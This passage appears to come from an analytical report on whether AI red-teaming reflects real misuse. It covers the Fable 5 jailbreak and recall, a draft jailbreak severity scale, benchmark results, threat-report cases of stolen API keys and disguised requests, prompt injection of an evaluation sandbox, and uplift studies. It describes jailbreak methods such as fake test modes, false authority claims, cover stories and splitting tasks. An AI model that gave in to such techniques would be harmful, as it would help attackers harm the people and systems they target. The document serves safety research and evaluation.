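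But the launch announcement also said that the UK institute had "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. In a separate internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that some attacks on the simple ones worked. It also said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

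So the claim was a limited one. It covered only universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic expected that narrower ones existed.

### Amazon's report and the government's order

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the government's reaction back to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 the week it launched when they found a jailbreak that they thought could help with a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials that was meant to cover another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

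On June 12, the government demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. It then imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone that evening.

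Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that the order gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any problems in it. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

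The order is a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was, because the government had other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were also unhappy about how widely Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model, and the company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. A source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns that week.

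### What the jailbreak unlocked

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the Amazon report in more detail. The technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic then tried the same problems on less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested eight models on the exploit code, and all of them, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

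This is good evidence that the particular answers in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. If someone tries a jailbreak only on easy flaws, it will find only easy flaws, even if it could find harder ones. To learn whether it could, testers would have to use it on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to such models, but it doesn't describe a test of that kind.

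Anthropic called the unlocked behaviour routine defensive work, which describes some of it better than the rest. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of permitted and forbidden uses. It classified fixing simple flaws as benign and finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, though Fable 5 blocks much of this flaw-finding as a precaution. It classified developing exploits as high-risk and wants to block it. The exploit code in the Amazon report seems to belong in the high-risk group, although defenders also write such code to prove that a flaw is real.

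Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported behaviour and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one fixed, known technique, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who changes the method. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. That isn't surprising if the jailbreak really was close to asking the model to fix some code, because a programmer and an attacker might type much the same thing.

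The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes this judgement to Anthropic. CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls, so its approval should be some evidence that the safeguards are strong, but it's hard to say how much without its methods or numbers.

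### Did the testers miss it?

A critic of pre-release testing could say that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and gave it a clean result, yet Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards within about two days of launch. This is fair as a complaint about how people read such results. An official who saw "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours" might easily have concluded that nobody could get past the safeguards at all.

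It's less convincing as a complaint about the testers, who were looking for a universal jailbreak. We can't infer how many narrow jailbreaks exist from the hours spent on that search. The launch announcement doesn't include the number of narrow ones the testers found, so we can't tell whether they missed this one, found something like it and thought it unimportant, or never tried anything so simple.

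Anthropic's defence depends on what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers can't perfectly separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so it sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. For Fable 5, it made this margin larger than in any earlier launch. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers but reach only material that Anthropic would allow if its classifiers were more precise. By June 30, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be of this minor kind.

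The second reading fits the known facts better, mainly because of the tests on weaker models. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, with a lot of money at stake, and the tests covered only what the Amazon researchers chose to show.

Making universal jailbreaks the main target is also a problem when testing safeguards against hacking. The standard makes sense for chemical and biological weapons, where an attacker needs correct answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that works on only two of them is of little use. But a hacker may need only one exploitable flaw in one widely used program. Anthropic's own draft rules for rating jailbreaks reflect this by allowing a higher rating when a narrow or unreliable technique reveals a critical new vulnerability. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to look for such techniques.

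The Amazon researchers were simulated attackers too. They were professionals stress-testing a model, and their company had been one of the first to receive an earlier Mythos model in April. They found something that other groups of simulated attackers hadn't reported, which shows that a small change in who tests, and what they look for, can change the result, but we can't infer from this what criminals would have found that week.

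### Screenshots, catalogues and what counts

Another claim came from someone closer to a real attacker, in that nobody had hired them to run a test. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, announced shortly after the launch that Fable 5 was "liberated". The hacker posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and said the method used several AI agents working together.

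Anthropic replied that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems. The hacker had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but the separate classifiers were still working. Anthropic also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5. It didn't say where they came from, but Opus 4.8 is an obvious candidate because it answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. The rest contained general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce really dangerous material.

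The review is the closest this case comes to evidence about real attackers, and it's somewhat reassuring. But a company can only review what it notices, and a classifier doesn't flag the attacks that get past it. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to look for attacks it missed at first.

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. A developer's report that its model is robust and the toxic answers that people quickly post on Twitter may both describe the model accurately, because they involve different requests.

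0DIN, a company that runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, tries every jailbreak in its collection on each new model and counts how many work. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which Anthropic shut off access to before 0DIN had finished testing.

The drop from 91 to 11 is probably a real improvement, though the unfinished test exaggerates it by an unknown amount. Hall doesn't say how large the collection is or what the 11 jailbreaks unlocked, so they could all be as minor as Anthropic says the others were. 0DIN also sells a tool for running this sort of test. In describing the shutdown, Hall blames Pliny's jailbreak for the government's order, which conflicts with Anthropic's account and with Herrera and Nolan's reporting.

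### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Much of this argument was about whether a given finding mattered, and there was no agreed way to decide. Ordinary software security has a standard score for the severity of a flaw. After the shutdown, Anthropic began work on a similar score for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

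An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for help that would significantly speed up an expert and could have severe consequences.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
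- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the provisional level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but can't lower it.

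Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, and we assume no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a higher rating. The same model behaviour today would get the jailbreak a CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

The scale would have helped in June, because people using it must state what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities. Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, the capability gain would presumably be zero and the rating CJS-0. But if an assessor scores only the answers that the finder happened to collect, a dangerous technique can get a low rating because the finder tried it on something easy.

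Because the baseline moves, the same jailbreak gets a lower rating as rival models improve, even if those rivals have weak safeguards and the total help available to attackers has increased. That's reasonable for deciding how urgently one company should fix a jailbreak, but it would be a poor way to judge whether the industry as a whole is getting safer.

### Later tests, and a later model

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a new programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for researchers to report hacking-related jailbreaks, and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. No universal jailbreak was known by then. Timm and colleagues also found none in August. They attribute this to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, going back to the classifiers that Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

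Anthropic kept changing the safeguards, however. Security workers had complained that the classifiers got in their way, and one quoted by SecurityBrief UK said that terms central to routine defensive work often triggered them. Anthropic had tightened the hacking safeguards in June, and in August it loosened the biology ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this cut biology blocks by about 85%, although the model still wouldn't help with sensitive areas such as virology. Within two months of the launch, the safeguards in use differed somewhat from those that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking.

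*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the largest independent test, put 7,826 harmful requests to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using another AI model as the attacker. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges rated it harmful. The study produced 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 with no human expert involved.

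That number is consistent with the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because the attacker could write a new prompt for each request. Many of the successes were also on subjects, such as misinformation, outside the three areas that Fable 5's new classifiers cover.

Under the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full on every model, fewer than 0.3% of attempts to get help with hacking drew a harmful answer from Fable 5, compared with 9.2% for Opus 4.8. But the requests in the study were for plainly harmful things, such as malware, so a test like that probably wouldn't have caught the Amazon technique, which looked like a request to repair some code.

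Adaptive attacks did far better than fixed ones, as in earlier studies. Old tricks such as ciphers and role-play templates succeeded 17 times in 46,956 attempts on Fable 5. A search attack succeeded on 5.0% of requests to Fable 5 and 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8. Much of this gap arose because Fable 5 often gave no answer. It replied to 56.1% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0%. Among the attempts that got a reply, the search attack worked about equally often on both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Giving no answer is a good outcome for a safeguard, but a developer under pressure to reduce false alarms may not be able to keep the reply rate that low.

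Some months later, Franco added the successor model, Fable 5.1, and found it easier to break. Across the same two kinds of attack, the success rate was 8.19%, compared with 2.72% for Fable 5 and 5.76% for Opus 4.8. The biggest change was in attacks that reworded a request more persuasively and had only one try, which worked on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63% of requests to Fable 5.1. Attacks on Fable 5.1 still rarely succeeded for hacking requests (1.2%), and the search attack succeeded about half as often as before on requests involving harm to children.

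Part of the increase may be due to the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the difference is due to the target model, but Franco hasn't done that yet. People also didn't check the judges' decisions on a large scale. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

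## What do people who really misuse AI do that testers did not simulate?

Most simulated attackers try to make a guarded model do something it should refuse. People whom companies and governments have caught misusing AI often avoid having to do this by stealing someone else's access, switching to a model with weak safeguards, or asking for things an honest customer might also want. They tend to be less inventive than testers at getting past a model's safeguards, but some are much better at the rest of the attack.

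Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies' own threat reports, and some from police and security agencies. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind studied about 200 incidents reported since January 2023 and found that most took little technical skill. Models couldn't run most of a hacking campaign on their own at the time, so that study is now mainly of historical interest.

### A hacktivist on stolen keys

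Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who attacked European political parties, news outlets and think tanks that spring.

The hacktivist first needed access to Claude, so they wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for API keys, the passwords that let a program use a paid service, and checked which ones still worked. They then rotated among the keys so their requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners. Published tests of safeguards generally skip this step because the testers already have access. Clymer and colleagues come closest to including it by proposing to count each ban as a number of lost hours.

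Next, a team of AI agents mapped the targets' systems and reviewed their code. The hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, to create an administrator account without a password. Claude helped write and debug the attack on a practice copy, and the attack worked on at least four websites.

Tests do cover breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute builds hacking ranges, which are practice networks for AI models to attack. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have solved the hardest range, which has no deliberately planted flaw. These ranges measure whether a model can break in, but they give little evidence about whether safeguards would stop a user who asked it to.

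The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. They took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and infected one victim's backups, presumably so that restoring them would let the hacktivist back in. Many published test scenarios end much earlier. In AgentDojo, for example, the attack counts as successful once the agent carries out the planted instruction.

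Finally, the hacktivist loaded tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data into a search engine on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Building it was ordinary software work, much like building a customer directory for a company, so a test that asks a model for malware wouldn't show whether the model would help with this.

The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic disrupted it, but the case study omits how the company noticed it, the detail someone designing a realistic test would most want to know.

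### A radio station in Bangui

In another case from the same report, a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily content for a local radio station. Anthropic believes the user was the local media coordinator for a Russian influence organisation.

Most of the planning happened before the user typed anything. The user brought topics and pro-Russian talking points and had Claude turn them into scripts and posts that seemed to come from local journalists. Published prompt sets such as Franco's include requests for misinformation, but only plainly harmful ones. A single radio script that criticises France is hardly harmful by itself, and most of the harm came from hiding who was behind the scripts and posts.

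The user also had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and create a system for scoring staff. When Claude pointed out that the scores were politically weighted, the user described the criteria in neutral terms and carried on. Testers would be unlikely to include a request for a staff appraisal system in a list of harmful prompts.

Claude refused the most aggressive request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user then switched to claims from anonymous sources. Adaptive testers also rewrite requests after a refusal, but they usually keep the same goal, whereas this user accepted a weaker version of the story and moved on. A test that scored only the original request would count the refusal as a complete success for the safeguards.

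Anthropic identified the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. It then removed the account and built automated detection for similar behaviour. By then the station was already broadcasting the material on FM radio. Pre-release tests have no equivalent of outside investigators and can't show how long an operation like this would last without them.

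### Requests that look like honest work

Real attackers often pose as security professionals. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group pretended to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

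Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that used the same pretence, telling Gemini to act as a security expert and saying it was auditing a router's software. Other attackers use security professionals' own tools. ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026, directs AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Its developer said it was for authorised testing, but criminals started using it within about a month. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that traffic from such AI-driven attacks may carry labels such as "authorized" and "security-scan".

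Testers know the cover-story trick well, but their tests seldom include requests where the cover story could easily be true. Asking for a working virus is suspicious even if the user says it is for a novel, whereas thousands of honest people audit router software for a living. The Fable 5 case centered on a request of this sort, to fix the problems in some code.

Sometimes the cover story is partly true. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money for it, claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies this person had broken into. A safeguard based only on the content of requests could not reliably distinguish this person's honest work from their dishonest work. A realistic test would include honest and dishonest security requests with identical wording, and check whether other information, such as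 the account's history, can be used to distinguish them.

Attackers also hide a harmful job by splitting it up. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes operators who gave Claude individual technical tasks that looked routine, without the context that would have revealed their purpose. Some tests come close. Li and colleagues let people spread an attack over a long conversation, and *Divide and Inject* splits up a planted instruction, but in both the target model eventually receives all the pieces.

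A real operation may split its work across several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently so that other companies' models could make the videos. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), describes people who seemed to use OpenAI's models together with those of another American developer. A single company can't easily reproduce this in a test, and a safeguard with access to only one company's share of the work has less evidence of misuse than the tester assumes.

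### Stolen, pooled and resold accounts

The hacktivist's stolen keys were not unusual. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic points out that criminals can sell a stolen key or use it to get free computing power and hide their identity, since the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

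Other attackers open accounts in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one group try to use a public program that automatically registers premium AI accounts, passes the bot and phone-number checks, and then cancels the subscription. A second group pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. Resellers also offer cheap access to leading models. One gang sold discounted "Claude" that was actually a different model, and stole its customers' real Anthropic logins.

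This is a serious problem for safety arguments that rely on bans. If an attacker needs a day to open a new account after each ban, 20 bans would add 20 days to the attack, and many people would give up. But an attacker with 100 working keys and a program that switches between them loses only a few seconds per ban. Clymer and colleagues propose having a team measure the delay that bans cause. If that team can't buy stolen keys, it will probably overestimate how long a criminal would need.

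Bans may still hinder the attackers described in the threat reports. Stolen keys take money or effort to find, their owners may cancel them, and one person's supply may run out. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long a typical attacker stays locked out after a ban.

### Switching to a model that won't refuse

If one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another. Tests of a single model can't capture this, because they end the attempt there and count the refusal in the developer's favour.

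In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) measured how hard it would be to misuse one alternative, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anybody can download. In May they tested it on requests about terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request. They then tried three kinds of jailbreak through DeepSeek's own paid service.

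| Kind of jailbreak | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old public jailbreak that claims the model is in a test mode | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The user's message and the operator's standing instructions |
| A fake safety check at the start of the model's own answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both of these and the opening of the answer |

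The first result is the most informative. Someone had posted that jailbreak on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacker gave up little quality to make it comply.

The times for the other two jailbreaks come from professional testers. A beginner might take longer to invent them but wouldn't need to, because copying the public jailbreak was enough. DeepSeek could block that jailbreak on its own service, but it can't change the copies of its model that people have already downloaded.

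In this case, a fixed set of old prompts would have simulated the attacker well. Static tests can work well on a poorly defended model, even though they badly underestimate the risk to a well-defended one.

There is good evidence that attackers choose such models. Investigators examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that most used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) attributes this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when the user describes the work as penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses). Struppek and colleagues tested a different model, and the FBI's description suggests that attackers who used the Chinese models often needed no jailbreak.

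Attackers have another reason to switch models, which is that some cost far less to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, reports that the cost varies more than a hundredfold between models, with no universal jailbreak for the two strongest below an estimated $14,000. An attacker who is free to choose will care less about those two than about whichever capable model is cheapest to jailbreak.

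Safeguards on the best models still matter for attacks that require the best model. Uren (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026) argued in June that freely available models had caught up with the best ones. If that's even roughly right, freely available models are already good enough for the routine break-ins that make up most of the reported cases. A more realistic test would let simulated attackers use any model they liked, and measure how much more they could do with the safeguarded model than without it.

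### Crude jailbreaks and skilled attacks

Criminals mostly add AI to methods they already use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and extort its owners. The victims were 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services, according to heise online's *Threat report*. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude analysed the stolen financial data to decide how much ransom to demand, and wrote alarming notes to display on the victims' screens. This kind of extortion is much older than chatbots, but here the AI did work that would otherwise have needed several people.

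The same Anthropic report describes North Korean IT workers who took remote jobs at American companies, apparently to raise money for the state's weapons programmes. Many lacked the skills for the job and consulted Claude constantly, both to get hired and to do the work. A safeguard may have nothing to block in this case, because the worker is asking for help with a programming task that the employer wants done, and the deception is about who is being paid.

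Scammers also use AI to improve existing schemes. OpenAI's October 2025 report found that a scam network apparently based in Cambodia was trying to work faster and make fewer errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that people who misuse its models typically combine them with ordinary websites and social media accounts. The security company Sophos (2026) finds that AI lets fraudsters use old tricks at larger scale and in better language.

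The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described hacking in much the same way on November 24, 2026. It had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used agent programs such as ARTEX, many of them originally red-team tools. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical criminal couldn't already get. The programs work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC thinks that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. (When AI models got into real systems during safety tests last summer, they too mostly used basic methods such as exposed passwords, as Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes.)

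But some real attackers are highly capable. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of criminals with an exploit that it believes AI helped develop for an unknown software flaw. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password get past the second login check. A group in China that included two undergraduates had AI agents search security products for flaws around the clock. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

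Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rewrote it until it went undetected. Nasr and colleagues used the same loop of proposing, scoring and revising against published defences, but the espionage group used it against security products, not Claude's safeguards.

Google found in early 2026 that attackers had made no breakthrough against the core safeguards of leading models, and the methods it describes, such as posing as an expert, are simple. Yet the same attackers can be patient and well organised once they have a model that cooperates. AI red teams often simulate nearly the opposite, an attacker who is highly skilled at jailbreaking but has no plan for what to do afterwards.

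Many jailbreak tests are harsher than reality in one respect, because few real attackers appear to work as hard on wording their prompts as contestants competing for a prize. But a low attack success rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the attackers who do the most damage may not need a difficult jailbreak.

### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Prompt injection shows a similar pattern. Google searched public web pages for injections and found mostly pranks, and Forcepoint found attackers reusing templates. The most serious reported case used a different route.

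A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel booking platforms began targeting AI companies in 2026. According to Anthropic, the criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox, a closed environment where the vendor runs automated tests. This exposed the credentials stored there, including working API keys for several AI providers. The criminal switched to those keys and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using similar techniques with small changes for each. The criminal was trying to access an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

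Other attackers used prompt injection against services built on LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many AI models, and again took the API keys.

Anthropic doesn't publish the wording of these attacks, so nobody can directly compare them with those written by an attacker such as GPT-Red. Repeating one successful attack with small changes is much simpler than training an attacker model, and closer to what Timm and colleagues did with public jailbreaks. But choosing the target took insight. The criminal attacked a machine with valuable credentials and perhaps nobody watching, whereas the attacks in AgentDojo target an assistant working for a user. GPT-Red might well have written a better injection, but it attacks only the positions that its developers give it.

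Flaws that researchers disclose can be more sophisticated. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security announced EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email could bypass several separate protections and make the assistant leak private data without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is good evidence of what a skilled attacker could have done to a real product, but it's a simulated attack like the others.

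Judging only by known cases, test injections are more polished than real ones. The tests' main weakness is where they place the injections. To imitate the sandbox attack, a developer would need to include its own test machines and its suppliers' systems among the targets.

### What the companies can't see

Like other threat intelligence, these reports describe only attackers who got caught. AI companies see only what happens on their own services, and they detect only part of that. Suppose 1,000 careless and 200 careful attackers use a model, and the company detects 60% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. It will catch 600 careless attackers and 10 careful ones. Careful attackers make up

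$$\frac{200}{1200} \approx 17\%$$

of the real total but only

$$\frac{10}{610} \approx 1.6\%$$

of the known cases. The numbers are invented, but any company that catches careless attackers more easily will have this problem, and will conclude that real attackers are cruder than they are.

The Bangui case shows that detection misses some misuse, since Anthropic needed a tip to find an account that was producing propaganda every day. Stolen keys make detection harder because the attacker's requests are mixed in with a legitimate customer's.

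Choosing which cases to publish creates a bias in the other direction. Anthropic states that its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. A reader who took them as a representative sample would think the average attacker was a spy or a gifted criminal. We don't know the size of either bias, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Anthropic's analysis of a larger collection, 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, helps with the second problem. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware. But requests for malware are among the easier ones for a safeguard to notice, so the true share among all attackers could be much lower if many of them ask for things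 as innocent as a searchable directory.

Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, among the operations in its September report. This is encouraging, and strong safeguards may have put attackers off. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the months the report covers, and attackers who got past its classifiers would be the hardest to find, so the report doesn't show which of these explains the result.

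Outsiders can't check most of this, because only Anthropic has the conversations. It also has a commercial interest in how dangerous its models and how good its safeguards appear. But the September report lists some of the attackers' domains and internet addresses, and outside investigators had documented the radio station independently. After the report, The National (2026) quoted a user of X who complained that Anthropic's statements couldn't be verified, which seems too harsh about the report as a whole.

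Police and security agencies gather evidence from victims or the attackers' own machines rather than from an AI company's logs, so their evidence can reveal the use of models whose developers publish no threat reports. It still over-represents careless attackers. Researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels by early November 2026 because their owners had left them exposed on the internet, and the FBI expects that many more are hidden behind firewalls.

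## Can volunteers stand in for people who would build a biological weapon?

Threat reports describe plenty of hackers, scammers and propagandists, but hardly anyone building a biological weapon. Developers who want to know whether a chatbot would help such a person therefore recruit volunteers to play the part. Volunteers can show fairly well whether one model helps beginners more than another, but not how likely an attack is, because there are too few real attempts to compare the volunteers with.

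### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, volunteers with no harmful intent attempt parts of a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for it. The researchers give some volunteers an AI model and the internet, and the rest only the internet. If the researchers assign people at random, the two groups should be similar in other respects, so the difference in their results estimates how much the model helps. If 30% of people succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

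The internet-only group matters because a lot of dangerous information is already public. A model that repeats what any search engine would find may produce alarming transcripts without giving any uplift.

### Written plans

Early studies asked people to write attack plans, and found that chatbots made little difference. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a study by RAND, an American research organisation, in which fifteen teams of three planned attacks in four invented scenarios. Some teams had a chatbot from summer 2023, and others had only the internet. Their plans were about equally viable, and RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. RAND also announced that language models don't increase this risk. Walsh (2024) said this may be an overstatement, because the teams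 had only written plans. Fifteen teams are also too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and everyone completed five written tasks about stages of making a weapon. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. OpenAI warned against relying on statistical significance here, because the usual standards guard against false alarms, and missing a real danger could do far more harm.

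Both studies tested models that are now very old. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a much clearer effect. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other two also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the internet-only group, 42% to the Sonnet 4 group and 63% to the Opus 4 group. Anthropic put the uplift from Opus 4 at 2.53-fold. All the participants still made critical errors.

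With groups this small, the ratio is very uncertain. The averages for the internet and Opus 4 groups each have a margin of 13 points. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

Few other companies were running such trials at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a review of seven AI developers, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. OpenAI's study was presumably excluded because it covered an older model.

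Amazon has since taken part in a much larger study. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 volunteers plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Each volunteer received about a page on the attacker they were playing, including the attacker's life history and motives. One group planned with only the internet, then revised the plan the next day with the model being tested. The other two groups planned once, one with the model and one without. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

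In biology, the model made no material difference, although experts rated its instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of cases. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and that uplift fell below the study's thresholds after Amazon added safeguards and retested. The biology result is reassuring, but the study set a high bar for material uplift. The improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans. A model that greatly helped people start a plan but did little to improve an existing one would not have counted as providing material uplift.

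A trial from November 2026 used a different comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes ten people who planned with Reflection's Beam and ten who planned with Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model. This measures what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available, which is a sensible question before releasing Beam. But if both models gave equally enormous help, the measured uplift would be zero. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks also uses a baseline that changes with the other models available.

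### Eight weeks in a laboratory

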